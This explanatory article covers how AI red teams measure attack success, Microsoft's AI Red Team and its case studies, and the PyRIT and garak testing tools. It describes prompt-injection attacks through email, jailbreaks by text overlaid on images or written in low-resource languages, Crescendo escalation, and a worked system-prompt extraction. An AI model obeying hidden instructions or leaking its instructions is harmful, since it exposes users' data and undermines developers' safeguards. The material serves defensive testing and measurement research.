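# How companies and security firms red-team language models: programmes, tools and release decisions

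## What AI red teaming is and how its results are counted

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model or product, with the owner's permission, to find security and safety faults before other people do. The term comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security professionals adopted it for staged attacks on an organisation's networks and staff. Most AI red teaming today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which generate text in reply to text. They are hard to test because a model can refuse a request on one try and comply with it on the next, and people can disagree about whether a reply is a failure.

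AI red teaming overlaps with penetration testing, benchmarking and bug bounties, and companies use the terms loosely. A penetration tester tries to break into a computer system within agreed limits and reports how they got in. An AI red team may do the same, but it also records faults that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a poison to anyone who asks in the right way. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs for comparing many models on one scale, whereas a red teamer can choose the next input based on the last reply. In a bug bounty, a company offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, so what it learns depends on what they choose to examine.

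Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from benchmarking. A team that runs thousands of stored attacks and publishes the percentage that worked produces something very like a benchmark score. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft position paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) attribute the blurred distinction to automation, since language models now write many of the attacks and also judge whether they worked.

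Any result also depends on whether the target was a bare model or a product. The model is the trained network. A product wraps it in instructions, filters, documents, user accounts and tools, and some products are agents, in which the model takes actions such as running code or sending mail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI Red Team, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and the attack works if the assistant follows them. Security people call this prompt injection, in which a model treats instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user or developer. A test of the model alone would not show how much damage the attack can do, because that depends on what the assistant may open and send. The fix can also lie outside the model. Microsoft's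 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) notes that such attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user, so tighter permissions limit the harm even when the injection succeeds.

The email attack is a security fault because it gives a stranger access or control they should not have. Harmful content, such as weapons instructions or abuse aimed at a particular group, is a problem because of the words themselves. Testers often look for it with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safety training or rules forbid. Security faults are usually easier to settle, since testers can check whether the private file reached the attacker. For hate speech or political persuasion, testers first need a rule about what counts, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom state one.

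### From scope to retest

A red-team programme consists of operations, which are planned exercises with a defined target, scope and end. The operator, who plans and runs the operation, first sets the scope, which specifies the version of the system to be tested, the accounts and methods to be used, and the end date. The operator then prepares a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. A teenager with a free account calls for different tests from a criminal group that can plant documents in a company's files.

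The operator then attacks by hand, with software, or both. A typical tool starts from a list of goals and passes each one through converters, which rewrite a test prompt, for example by translating it. Dreadnode, a security company, calls them transforms. A scorer determines whether each attempt succeeded. It may be a rule that searches for a phrase, a trained classifier, or a second language model with grading instructions. In garak, an open-source testing tool, scorers are called detectors.

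Scorers make mistakes, so someone has to triage the results by discarding false alarms, merging duplicates and ranking the rest by severity. The remaining results go into the report as findings. A finding is a recorded fault with its evidence, severity and steps to reproduce it. Other people often fix the faults. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to address them, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

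After the repair, the team does a retest, repeating the original attack on the changed system. It can keep that attack as a regression test and run it after every later change to check that the fault has not returned. It can also add the test to the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated steps that assemble, test and deploy software after each change. Some companies also make the result a release gate, which a product must pass, or have formally waived, before release.

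Three kinds of organisation do this work. An internal team belongs to the company that makes the system, so it can start before release and question the engineers, but it reports to executives who want to release it. A tool supplier writes software that generates attacks and scores the replies, which customers run themselves. An outside tester works under contract for a set period, usually with less knowledge of the system but a fresh perspective. One company may use all three. Microsoft has an internal red team and says that over the past year it also worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. All of these parties have an interest in the figures they publish, since suppliers benefit from high attack success rates and developers from low ones.

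Red-team reports often refer to the same public frameworks. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications lists leading security risks in products that run on language models, and testers use it as a checklist and a source of shared labels for findings. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which helps teams plan attacks and describe which steps worked. Companies use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute, to organise all their work on AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

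### One try or fifty

None of these frameworks sets a standard way to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test goals that a scorer counts as successful. Gao (2026) observes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection reports such a rate, and that an automated judge rather than a person assigns it.

The reported success rate can depend heavily on whether it counts attempts or goals. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 2% chance of success. The rate per attempt is then 2%. If the operator tries every goal 50 times and counts a goal as met when any try works, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the attack meets about 64% of its goals. Two testers could therefore correctly report 2% and 64% for the same system.

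Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found this mismatch in a well-known comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, scored 89%. An older method called GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, scored 31%. But GCG got one reply per goal, at the end of a 500-step search, while the newer method got 392 (eight replies at each of 49 settings) and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest that a fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the strings from its own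 search.

They also reran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 49 replies to each of 100 prompts at every setting. The single-reply rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness made success less likely for many prompts, but it gave a small chance of success to others that had practically never worked. Over 49 tries, a small chance on each try adds up to a much larger chance of at least one success.

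That spread also matters for the 2% example, in which every goal had the same chance of success. If attempts at 2% of the goals always succeeded and attempts at the rest always failed, the average success rate per attempt would still be 2%, but 50 tries at each goal would meet only 2% of the goals. Converting a single-try rate into a best-of-50 rate therefore requires the results for each goal, not just the average.

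Repeating unmodified prompts is also a stronger baseline than the ones many published jailbreaks have been tested against. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per goal but the unmodified prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts scored 31%, the best jailbreak scored 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same unmodified prompts 50 tries at a high randomness setting and got 83% on that model. The two studies used different scorers, so their figures are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the scorers to mostly agree. Even so, the 88% is weak evidence for the sophisticated method, since repeating the unmodified prompts came within five points of it.

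The prompts were another weakness. Chu and colleagues had written 160 of them to represent violations of the usage policies of large AI providers, and in some categories the models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts on the first request, without any modification. Several of the adult-content prompts ask for things like tips on using dating apps or an explanation of how paid subscriptions work. The Microsoft researchers compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Answering a harmless question is not a safety failure, so a high rate on such a list mostly reflects the choice of prompts. The researchers also distrust comparisons between categories, because one set of prompts may be harder than another.

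The same test can give different attack success rates on different runs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) suggests repeating the whole test and treating the result as a rough benchmark. Promptfoo, a tool supplier, draws on the Microsoft paper in its guide *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* and advises readers to check the number of tries, the set of prompts and the judge behind any rate.

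### When the scorer is wrong

If 20 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, it will report 67 successes, 49 of which are actually failures.

| | Scorer reports success | Scorer reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and 49 of the 67 reported successes are false. There are so many more failures than successes that misclassifying a small share of them produces more false successes than real ones. The distortion is worst for well-defended systems, because the same scorer would still report 50 successes if no attack worked at all.

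Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If *a* is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = (share of successes caught × *a*) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*)).

Here that is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067. Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the formula to recover the 0.02: (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02. This works only if the error rates are correct for the system under test, and they vary from one system to the next.

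The paper describes two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a scorer that judges about 80% of the replies from each correctly. The scorer reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Solving the formula for the scorer's error rates shows that it must catch 76% of successful attacks and wrongly count 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A buyer would conclude that the first system was safer, even though the whole difference comes from the scorer.

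Those systems are hypothetical, but the researchers also cite a published case in which changing the scorer reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based scorer gave one jailbreak a 24% success rate on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that changing the scorer in commonly used open-source scanners can also alter the success rate significantly, even when the attacks and replies stay the same.

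Scorers' accuracy in practice is less certain. The most pessimistic estimate comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal. They attacked four open models with five methods, ran a first scorer over the replies, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The text reverses the percentages, but its other figures fit this reading.) The researchers then tested four other scorers on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

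This measures the scorers' accuracy only on doubtful replies, not over a whole test. Most replies in a red-team run are refusals or irrelevant text, which are easy to score. The researchers left out everything the first scorer had passed as safe because labelling it would have used up their budget. Still, reports count flagged replies as successes, so errors in scoring them directly affect the reported success rate.

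Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false success. If the scorer in the table judges 50 attempts at a goal that never truly succeeds, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success 92% of the time. Best-of-N, one of the five methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times per request. In one of the paper's comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In the table that share is 18 out of 67, which reduces the rate from 6.7% to 1.8%, slightly below the true rate because the scorer missed two successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also advises collecting several flagged replies per goal before concluding that the attack worked. Adding more scorers did not solve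 the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

All of this arithmetic assumes that each reply has a true label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, study replies on which careful people reasonably differ. The usual way to check a model-based scorer is to collect several human ratings of each reply, reduce them to one label, and count how often the scorer matches it. But a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible has to pick one, and a scorer may choose differently from a person. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable; adding a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose. They compared the usual check with their own on five commercial models that rated toxicity in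 a public set of online comments. The scorer selected by the usual check performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by theirs.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers who report success rates first write down what counts as success, which goals matter, and under what conditions the attacker works. Testers should compare rates only when they estimate comparable quantities, and should check that complying with each prompt would really break the rule in question. They should also publish the scorer's error rates separately for each target and each attack method, and correct the results statistically where the error rates differ much. That last step probably takes the most work, because it requires human labels for many combinations of target and attack, and the researchers say that jailbreak studies rarely do it. Readers usually can't make the corrections later unless the testers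 logged their data in great detail.

Microsoft has publicly endorsed this line of research. Hanna Wallach, a co-author of both Microsoft papers, founded the company's Sociotechnical Alignment Center in 2022, and Microsoft Research's *STAC* (2024) describes the centre's emphasis on measuring the risks and capabilities of AI systems. Microsoft credits the centre with finding significant validity gaps in common red-team metrics and in model-based scoring, and accepts that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. The criticism applies to rates that people want to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly allow for red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. In such red teaming, an operator who gets private mail out of an assistant even once has a finding, whatever the success rate.

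## Microsoft's AI Red Team: how the work is organised

Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team and still leads it, began by bringing together cybersecurity experts, according to Microsoft. They tested classical machine-learning models, each trained for one narrow job such as filtering spam or naming the object in a photograph. They looked for ordinary security holes and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model misreads it. In one well-known academic example, researchers changed the pixels in a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier mistook the panda for a gibbon. In his SC Media column *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that industry professionals shrugged at this result because they did not think it applied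 to their own systems.

Microsoft's AI Red Team tried to win over sceptics by publishing its process, its tools and a taxonomy of the failures it had found. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE also released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of the ATLAS catalogue. In 2022 the team got access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT's public release, and Siva Kumar writes that its tools, taxonomy and processes suddenly stopped working. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a wrong label is plainly a failure, but GPT-4 could write almost anything. The team had to work out again who would attack such a system and what harm they could do. The likely attackers now included foul-mouthed children and malicious adults with little technical ability, as well as the criminals and state-backed hackers already familiar to security teams.

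The team also took on harms that involve no security breach, such as offensive or invented content, which Microsoft classes as "responsible AI". Siva Kumar has said that it took time to make the case for covering both these harms and security. In 2021 operations dealt mainly with application security, and harmful content took up more of the work in later years. The targets have also become more varied. Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, a digest of a March 2026 Fast Company article, quotes Tori Westerhoff of the AI Red Team as saying that it sees anything from a product feature to a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The team also tests for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

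### Who the testers are and what they test

Siva Kumar writes that the team includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers. Its members speak 17 languages fluently in total, and 95% speak more than one. Some are military veterans, and some have been in prison. He does not give the team's size. Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, has a background in cognitive neuroscience rather than cybersecurity, according to The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025).

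The *Lessons* paper, which Microsoft published in January 2025, recommends keeping people at the centre of the work, even though operators rely heavily on PyRIT, the team's own open-source testing tool. One reason it gives is that a security engineer may not know whether a model's answer about a toxin would help someone make it, or whether a phrase in Telugu is an insult. Operators also read and view a great deal of disturbing material, so the paper recommends that employers let them step away when they need to and offer mental health support.

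The team concentrates on what Microsoft calls "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". Siva Kumar says his team has tested every flagship model on Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models), every flagship Copilot assistant and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small language models. Microsoft decides which products count as flagships. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) makes a similar claim about the Azure OpenAI and Phi models released in 2024, but that claim covers pre-release review and red teaming together.

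Most products can't have their own red-team operation. Microsoft's pre-release reviewers handled nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026, while the red team reports just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if each operation covered several products, the great majority of releases would have depended on their own developers' tests or on Microsoft's central automated measurements.

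The red team leaves repairs to the product teams, as it did with Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends mail and schedules meetings for office workers. The AI Red Team and the staff who review sensitive uses of AI identified jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work as the main risks. Cowork's developers then built their own evaluations for those risks and added safeguards. The agent must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already allow it, and it can open only what the user can open.

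Microsoft reports that Cowork's evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance", but doesn't say higher than what, or by how much. The developers who built the safeguards ran those evaluations themselves. It makes sense to leave repairs to the developers, who know the code and control the engineers' time, but a red-team finding then leads to a fix only if they do the work. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules on AI, also draws on red-team operations when it decides which rules to write next.

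### How the team describes an attack

Operators plan and record their work with a five-part threat model. The system is whatever they are testing, from a bare model to a complete application, and the actor is the person they imitate. The third part is tactics, techniques and procedures, a phrase borrowed from conventional security. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance, a technique is a way of completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The weakness is the fault that lets the attack work, and the impact is the resulting harm.

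The *Lessons* paper applies this to the mail-summarising assistant from the previous section. The assistant is the system and the scammer is the actor. The technique is a type of prompt injection that Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack. The procedure is to send the user a message with hidden instructions to show a malicious link, then wait for the user to ask for a summary. The weakness is that language models often have trouble telling instructions from the text they are supposed to process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal the user's data or install malware.

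Separating the parts makes it easier to see where a defence could act. A filter might catch the hidden instructions before they reach the model. The application might hide links from unknown senders, which would prevent the harm even though the model's weakness remained. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025), a blog post accompanying the paper, describes the common structure as a way to interpret and share a wide range of safety and security findings.

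The actor can be a user with no hostile intent. In one of the paper's five case studies, operators played an ordinary user, and in another they played a user in distress.

| System | Actor | What the operators did | Weakness | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Laid text with malicious instructions over an image | Too little safety training | Illegal content |
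| Large language model | Scammer | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software | Too little safety training | Someone falls for a scam |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Held long conversations about depression and self-harm | Poor safety training | Damage to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Asked for people such as a boss and a secretary without giving their sex | Possible bias in the model | Images that reinforce stereotypes |
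| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Uploaded a specially made video file | Server tricked into making requests for the attacker | Access to internal resources |

The paper advises operators to start with impact, although it comes last in the threat model. They first ask what harm the system could do in the real world, then work backwards through the ways an attacker could cause it. For the mail assistant, they might begin with private correspondence reaching a stranger, or with a message sent in the user's name. In either case, they would look at what the assistant can open and send before considering how to word an attack.

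An operator who starts from a list of jailbreaks is more likely to produce outputs that look alarming but matter little. Early jailbreaks were so often demonstrated with a recipe for meth or instructions for hotwiring a car that, according to Siva Kumar, AI red teamers joke that everyone now knows both. A company learns little about the risks of its mail assistant from either example.

To predict a system's impact, operators consider what it can do and where people will use it. Some attacks work only on more capable models. A model that cannot decode base64, a way of writing data as plain text, will not follow harmful instructions written in it, but a larger model might. Siva Kumar also finds larger models easier to jailbreak, because their training makes them better at following instructions, including an attacker's. A small model can still do serious harm, since a mistake that would be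 trivial in a fiction-writing tool could injure someone if the same model were summarising patient records.

Operators who work backwards can plan only for harms they have imagined. This is a practical reason to have a varied staff and some open-ended exploration, since a team of security engineers might never have thought to play a person in distress.

### Simple attacks on whole systems

The paper's most contested claim, at least among academic researchers, is that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses the numbers inside a model to calculate how small changes to the input would shift the output, then keeps the changes that make the desired reply more likely. GCG, the string-searching method from the previous section, works this way. Such attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require a full copy of the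 model, which most commercial services don't provide.

Two of the case studies support the claim directly. The model that read images and text resisted malicious requests much better when they arrived as text than when operators laid the words over a picture, which anyone with basic image-editing software could do. The video application could be attacked without targeting its AI model, because it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A crafted file could make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. Fixing this requires updating FFmpeg, and safety training for the model would not have helped.

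Another operation combined several simple steps. The operators wrote prompts in a language with little training data, which got the system to reveal the names of its internal functions. They then used a cross-prompt injection to produce a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. Testing the model alone could have shown that it disclosed too much in one language, but not that this could lead to a data leak.

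These examples show that simple attacks can work. The paper also claims that they work "as well as" gradient-based attacks, but none of the five case studies compares the two on the same target, so that claim rests on the team's experience. Siva Kumar adds that when his team scanned forums such as 4chan, Reddit and Discord, it found no computer-generated strings like those GCG produces, while handwritten jailbreaks were rampant. This is useful evidence about what amateurs share, but it reveals little about well-funded attackers, who would have no reason to post a working method on such forums.

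Chouldechova and colleagues, also at Microsoft, provide some further support for simple methods. They found that repeating unmodified prompts worked almost as well on one Llama 2 model as the best published jailbreak, though they did not test attacks on whole systems. Gradient-based attacks are still a realistic threat to models whose weights anyone can download, including Microsoft's Phi models. The paper's advice to try simple techniques first is therefore easier to defend than its general comparison of simple and gradient-based attacks. Real attackers are likely to start with simple techniques, and an operator with two weeks should probably do the same.

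In the scam case study, operators built a proof of concept in which a jailbroken model held a spoken conversation with its intended victim. No existing benchmark covered this, which fits the paper's view that red teaming should explore new kinds of harm rather than score known ones. The chatbot and image generator case studies illustrate the lesson that responsible AI harms are common but hard to measure. There is no agreed correct reply to someone who is grieving. A single picture of a male boss is not evidence of bias, so operators had to generate many images and label them by hand. The paper explains how the team tested both systems but gives no failure rates, so readers can copy the methods but can't tell how well either product did.

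### Counting operations

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, so some operations covered more than one product. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the split as 45% AI-powered apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model rather than models alone.

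Microsoft reports more than 100 operations for 2025 alone, 1.5 times as many as the year before. The earlier figure is probably the 67 that Quinn's *New Report Lifts the Lid on Microsoft’s Responsible AI Development* cites from Microsoft's previous transparency report, since 1.5 times 67 is 100.5, which is consistent with the 2025 count.

The figure of 67 is harder to reconcile with the longer count. If the team spread its 2024 operations evenly over the year, it had completed about 56 by the end of October, which would leave only about 25 of the 80 or so for 2021 to 2023. Assuming Microsoft counted operations the same way both times, most of the experience behind the *Lessons* paper came from less than a year of work. All these figures are Microsoft's own, and the press repeated them without checking.

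The totals also measure activity rather than results. A few days' work on a plugin and a long examination of a frontier model would each add one to the total, and splitting the same work into shorter exercises would raise it. With these totals, Microsoft does not publish how many faults the operations found, how serious they were, or what share the product teams repaired. It has a severity scale for AI faults, so it could presumably sort its findings by severity.

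A count of faults would be ambiguous, because a high number could mean weak products or skilled testers. A better measure of whether the work makes products safer would be the share of serious faults repaired, along with how long each repair took and the result of the retest. The rise from 67 operations to more than 100 means Microsoft is doing more red teaming, but without those figures it is unclear whether customers are better protected.

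### Help from outside

Running more operations will not help if nobody on the team understands the risk being tested. A Microsoft Research workshop description, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), says that companies have adopted generative AI faster than anyone has built the infrastructure to red team it responsibly. Microsoft worked over the past year with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in the most severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons, in addition to the ten outside firms with general expertise.

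Microsoft has also signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Government evaluators with national security expertise can now help examine how Microsoft's models and systems behave when someone tries to misuse them or get past their safeguards. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) also lists better measurement and testing methods among the aims, so the cooperation includes research as well as tests of particular products.

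In July 2026 the red team launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's announcement, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, acknowledges that many of the highest-risk failures require technical, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply. Through EXTRA, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part in operations directly and could fill gaps in the team's knowledge of particular attacks, languages or cultures.

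The university gifts are unrestricted, which means that Microsoft does not tell the labs what to study or ask for particular results. Some labs study how people can attack or manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000 for its existing work on the long-term effects of highly capable systems, according to NYU (2026). That amount is less than an American university typically spends on one doctoral student in a year. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the gifts totalled $450,000.

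The lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, but it also means they are not required to test Microsoft products, so the 18 labs should not be counted as additional outside testers. The specialist network is closer to a group of outside testers, but Microsoft was still building it in July 2026.

### Does the field test too narrowly?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that the field has come to focus too much on faults in individual models. They trace red teaming to Prussian army war games and to US military training, set up after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. On this view, a red team should question a project before anyone commits to it, whereas AI companies mostly use theirs to attack something they have already built.

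Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming at two levels. Micro-level work probes the model for its limits and unexpected behaviour. Macro-level work follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. At the data stage, it would check whom the training data leaves out and who could tamper with it. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and to people who still depend on the system.

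They add six recommendations:

- study how the parts of a system interact, as well as testing each part;
- combine red teaming with ordinary testing and validation;
- create shared channels for reporting flaws that may affect several companies' products;
- pass findings between the macro and micro levels in both directions;
- include risks that emerge from interactions, for example between several agents, in threat models;
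- keep watching for changes in behaviour after release.

The paper makes an argument about the field rather than surveying what companies do. Its evidence that testing concentrates on models comes from other publications, including Microsoft's *Lessons* paper, which makes the same criticism. Its examples of companies that test finished products are Anthropic and OpenAI.

Microsoft's practice meets the narrowest version of this criticism fairly well. Most of the products in its caseload were complete applications or components of them, and the fault in the video case had nothing to do with the model. The team includes social scientists as well as engineers, which Majumdar and colleagues also call for. Its recent work extends to other stages of their scheme. Microsoft says the team has studied how to detect backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted) in models that anyone can download.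 The team has also studied memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a system to store false information and rely on it later.

The answer is weaker at the start and end of a product's life. In the Cowork case, the red team helped identify risks before the developers ran their evaluations, which is earlier than attacking a finished product. But none of the five published case studies covers whether the product should exist. The distressed-user case covers conversations, but Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to consider slower effects, such as changes in how people behave after long use. Microsoft does review sensitive uses before release and monitor products afterwards, but other teams do most of that work.

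Whether this counts as a gap depends on how broadly one defines "red teaming". If it includes every critical question from a product's conception to its retirement, it becomes hard to distinguish from risk management as a whole, and no team could say when an operation was finished. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would be difficult to coordinate, that the tools for it do not yet exist, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Microsoft's division of labour avoids some of these problems if the teams pass on what they learn.

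That condition is the hardest one to check from outside. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation should track each issue, rank it, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused new problems, because otherwise red teaming is just for show. The *Lessons* paper recommends much the same process, with repeated rounds of attack and repair that it calls break-fix cycles. But Microsoft's published totals don't go beyond the number of operations, so an outsider cannot tell how many of those cycles ended with a confirmed repair.

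## PyRIT and garak: two open-source tools for testing models

PyRIT and garak are free, open-source programs that send attacks to a language model and score its replies automatically. Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it in February 2024. NVIDIA maintains garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Garak comes with ready-made attacks that an operator can run against a model, whereas PyRIT supplies the parts for building a test around a particular system.

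Before PyRIT, Microsoft had released Counterfit in 2021 to automate attacks on classical machine-learning systems, but Microsoft (2024) found that it did not suit generative AI. In the PyRIT announcement, Microsoft also credits garak as earlier work. garak's lead author, Leon Derczynski, first kept its code in his own account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the project later moved to NVIDIA's account.

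According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, PyRIT enabled Microsoft's team to move from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation. Automation also lets the team repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works.

### One conversation through PyRIT

Suppose a public library has a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. To test whether the chatbot keeps its instructions confidential, an operator adds a meaningless string, K7-QX-4419, to them and tells the chatbot never to reveal it. Leaking the string would do no damage, but it would show that a user might be able to extract instructions that matter.

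PyRIT calls the chatbot being tested the "target". It uses the same word for other models that receive prompts during a test, such as the one that writes the attacks. According to Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT can connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, to any service with a web address, and to web pages through an automated browser.

The attack strategy, called an orchestrator in early versions, controls the order of events. A single-turn strategy sends one message, while a multi-turn strategy continues until it reaches the goal or a message limit. Microsoft's *User Guide* lists several published strategies, including Crescendo, which starts with innocent requests and escalates gradually. For the library, the operator chooses a multi-turn strategy with a limit of ten turns and gives a second language model the goal of obtaining the string, without telling it what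 the string is.

Each turn then has five steps:

1. The attacking model writes a message in English.
2. A converter translates the message into Spanish.
3. PyRIT sends the Spanish message to the chatbot and receives its reply.
4. A scorer searches the reply for K7-QX-4419.
5. Memory stores the message, its translation, the reply and the score.

The attacking model might begin by asking about opening hours, and the chatbot answers normally. Next it asks how the library set up the chatbot, and the chatbot declines to discuss it. The scorer doesn't find the string in either reply, so the attacking model reads the latest one and tries a different approach. On the sixth turn, the chatbot describes its instructions and includes the string. The scorer returns "true" and the strategy ends the conversation.

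The translation is there because a model may follow its rules less reliably in some languages. An operator could replace it with a converter that rewrites the text in another way or turns it into audio or an image. Microsoft designed prompts, targets, converters, attacks and scorers to be interchangeable, so the operator could also connect the next version of the chatbot and keep everything else the same.

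Using a random string makes scoring much easier. If the operator had planted the word "heron", the chatbot might have leaked it in Spanish as "garza", and a search for the English word would have missed it. A random string should stay the same in translation, and it is very unlikely to appear in a reply by chance. The attacking model does not know the string, so it cannot cause a false alarm by getting the chatbot to repeat it. The search would still miss the string if the chatbot put a space between every character.

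Most real goals are harder to score. To detect abusive language, an operator would need a trained classifier or another language model, and either can make the errors described earlier. PyRIT's scorers can return true or false, a category or a point on a scale. They can use a language model, Microsoft's content-safety service or the operator's own rules. A person can also make the final decision or edit an attack message before PyRIT sends it, according to the page for Talk Python's podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

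Memory keeps the record in a database on the operator's computer or in Microsoft's cloud. If the operator later discovers that the scorer missed strings with spaces, they can search the stored replies again without paying for new conversations. New conversations would also go differently, so they could not correct the old result.

PyRIT has since gained features for people who do not want to assemble every test themselves. CoPyRIT is a graphical interface for operators who attack by hand, and "scenarios" combine strategies with sets of goals for standard assessments. According to *PyRIT Valuta*, a page about the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake, version 1.0.0 appeared on 24 July 2026 with attacks adapted from garak, and version 1.1.0 followed on 4 September. Rubinlake also reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September, though this isn't a count of users because automated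 build systems download packages too.

Microsoft also sells access to PyRIT's techniques through its cloud. The AI Red Teaming Agent, which Microsoft (2025) introduced that April, groups attacks as easy, moderate or difficult and reports an attack success rate. At launch, its attacks were designed to succeed in a single turn, so it would not have run the six-turn conversation with the library's chatbot.

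### The same chatbot in garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a program that sends data to the machines on a network and analyses the responses to find out what those machines are running. garak sends prompts to a model and analyses the replies. They call the connection to the target a generator, because the target generates the text. Almost anything that accepts and returns text can serve as one, even a dialogue system that contains no language model.

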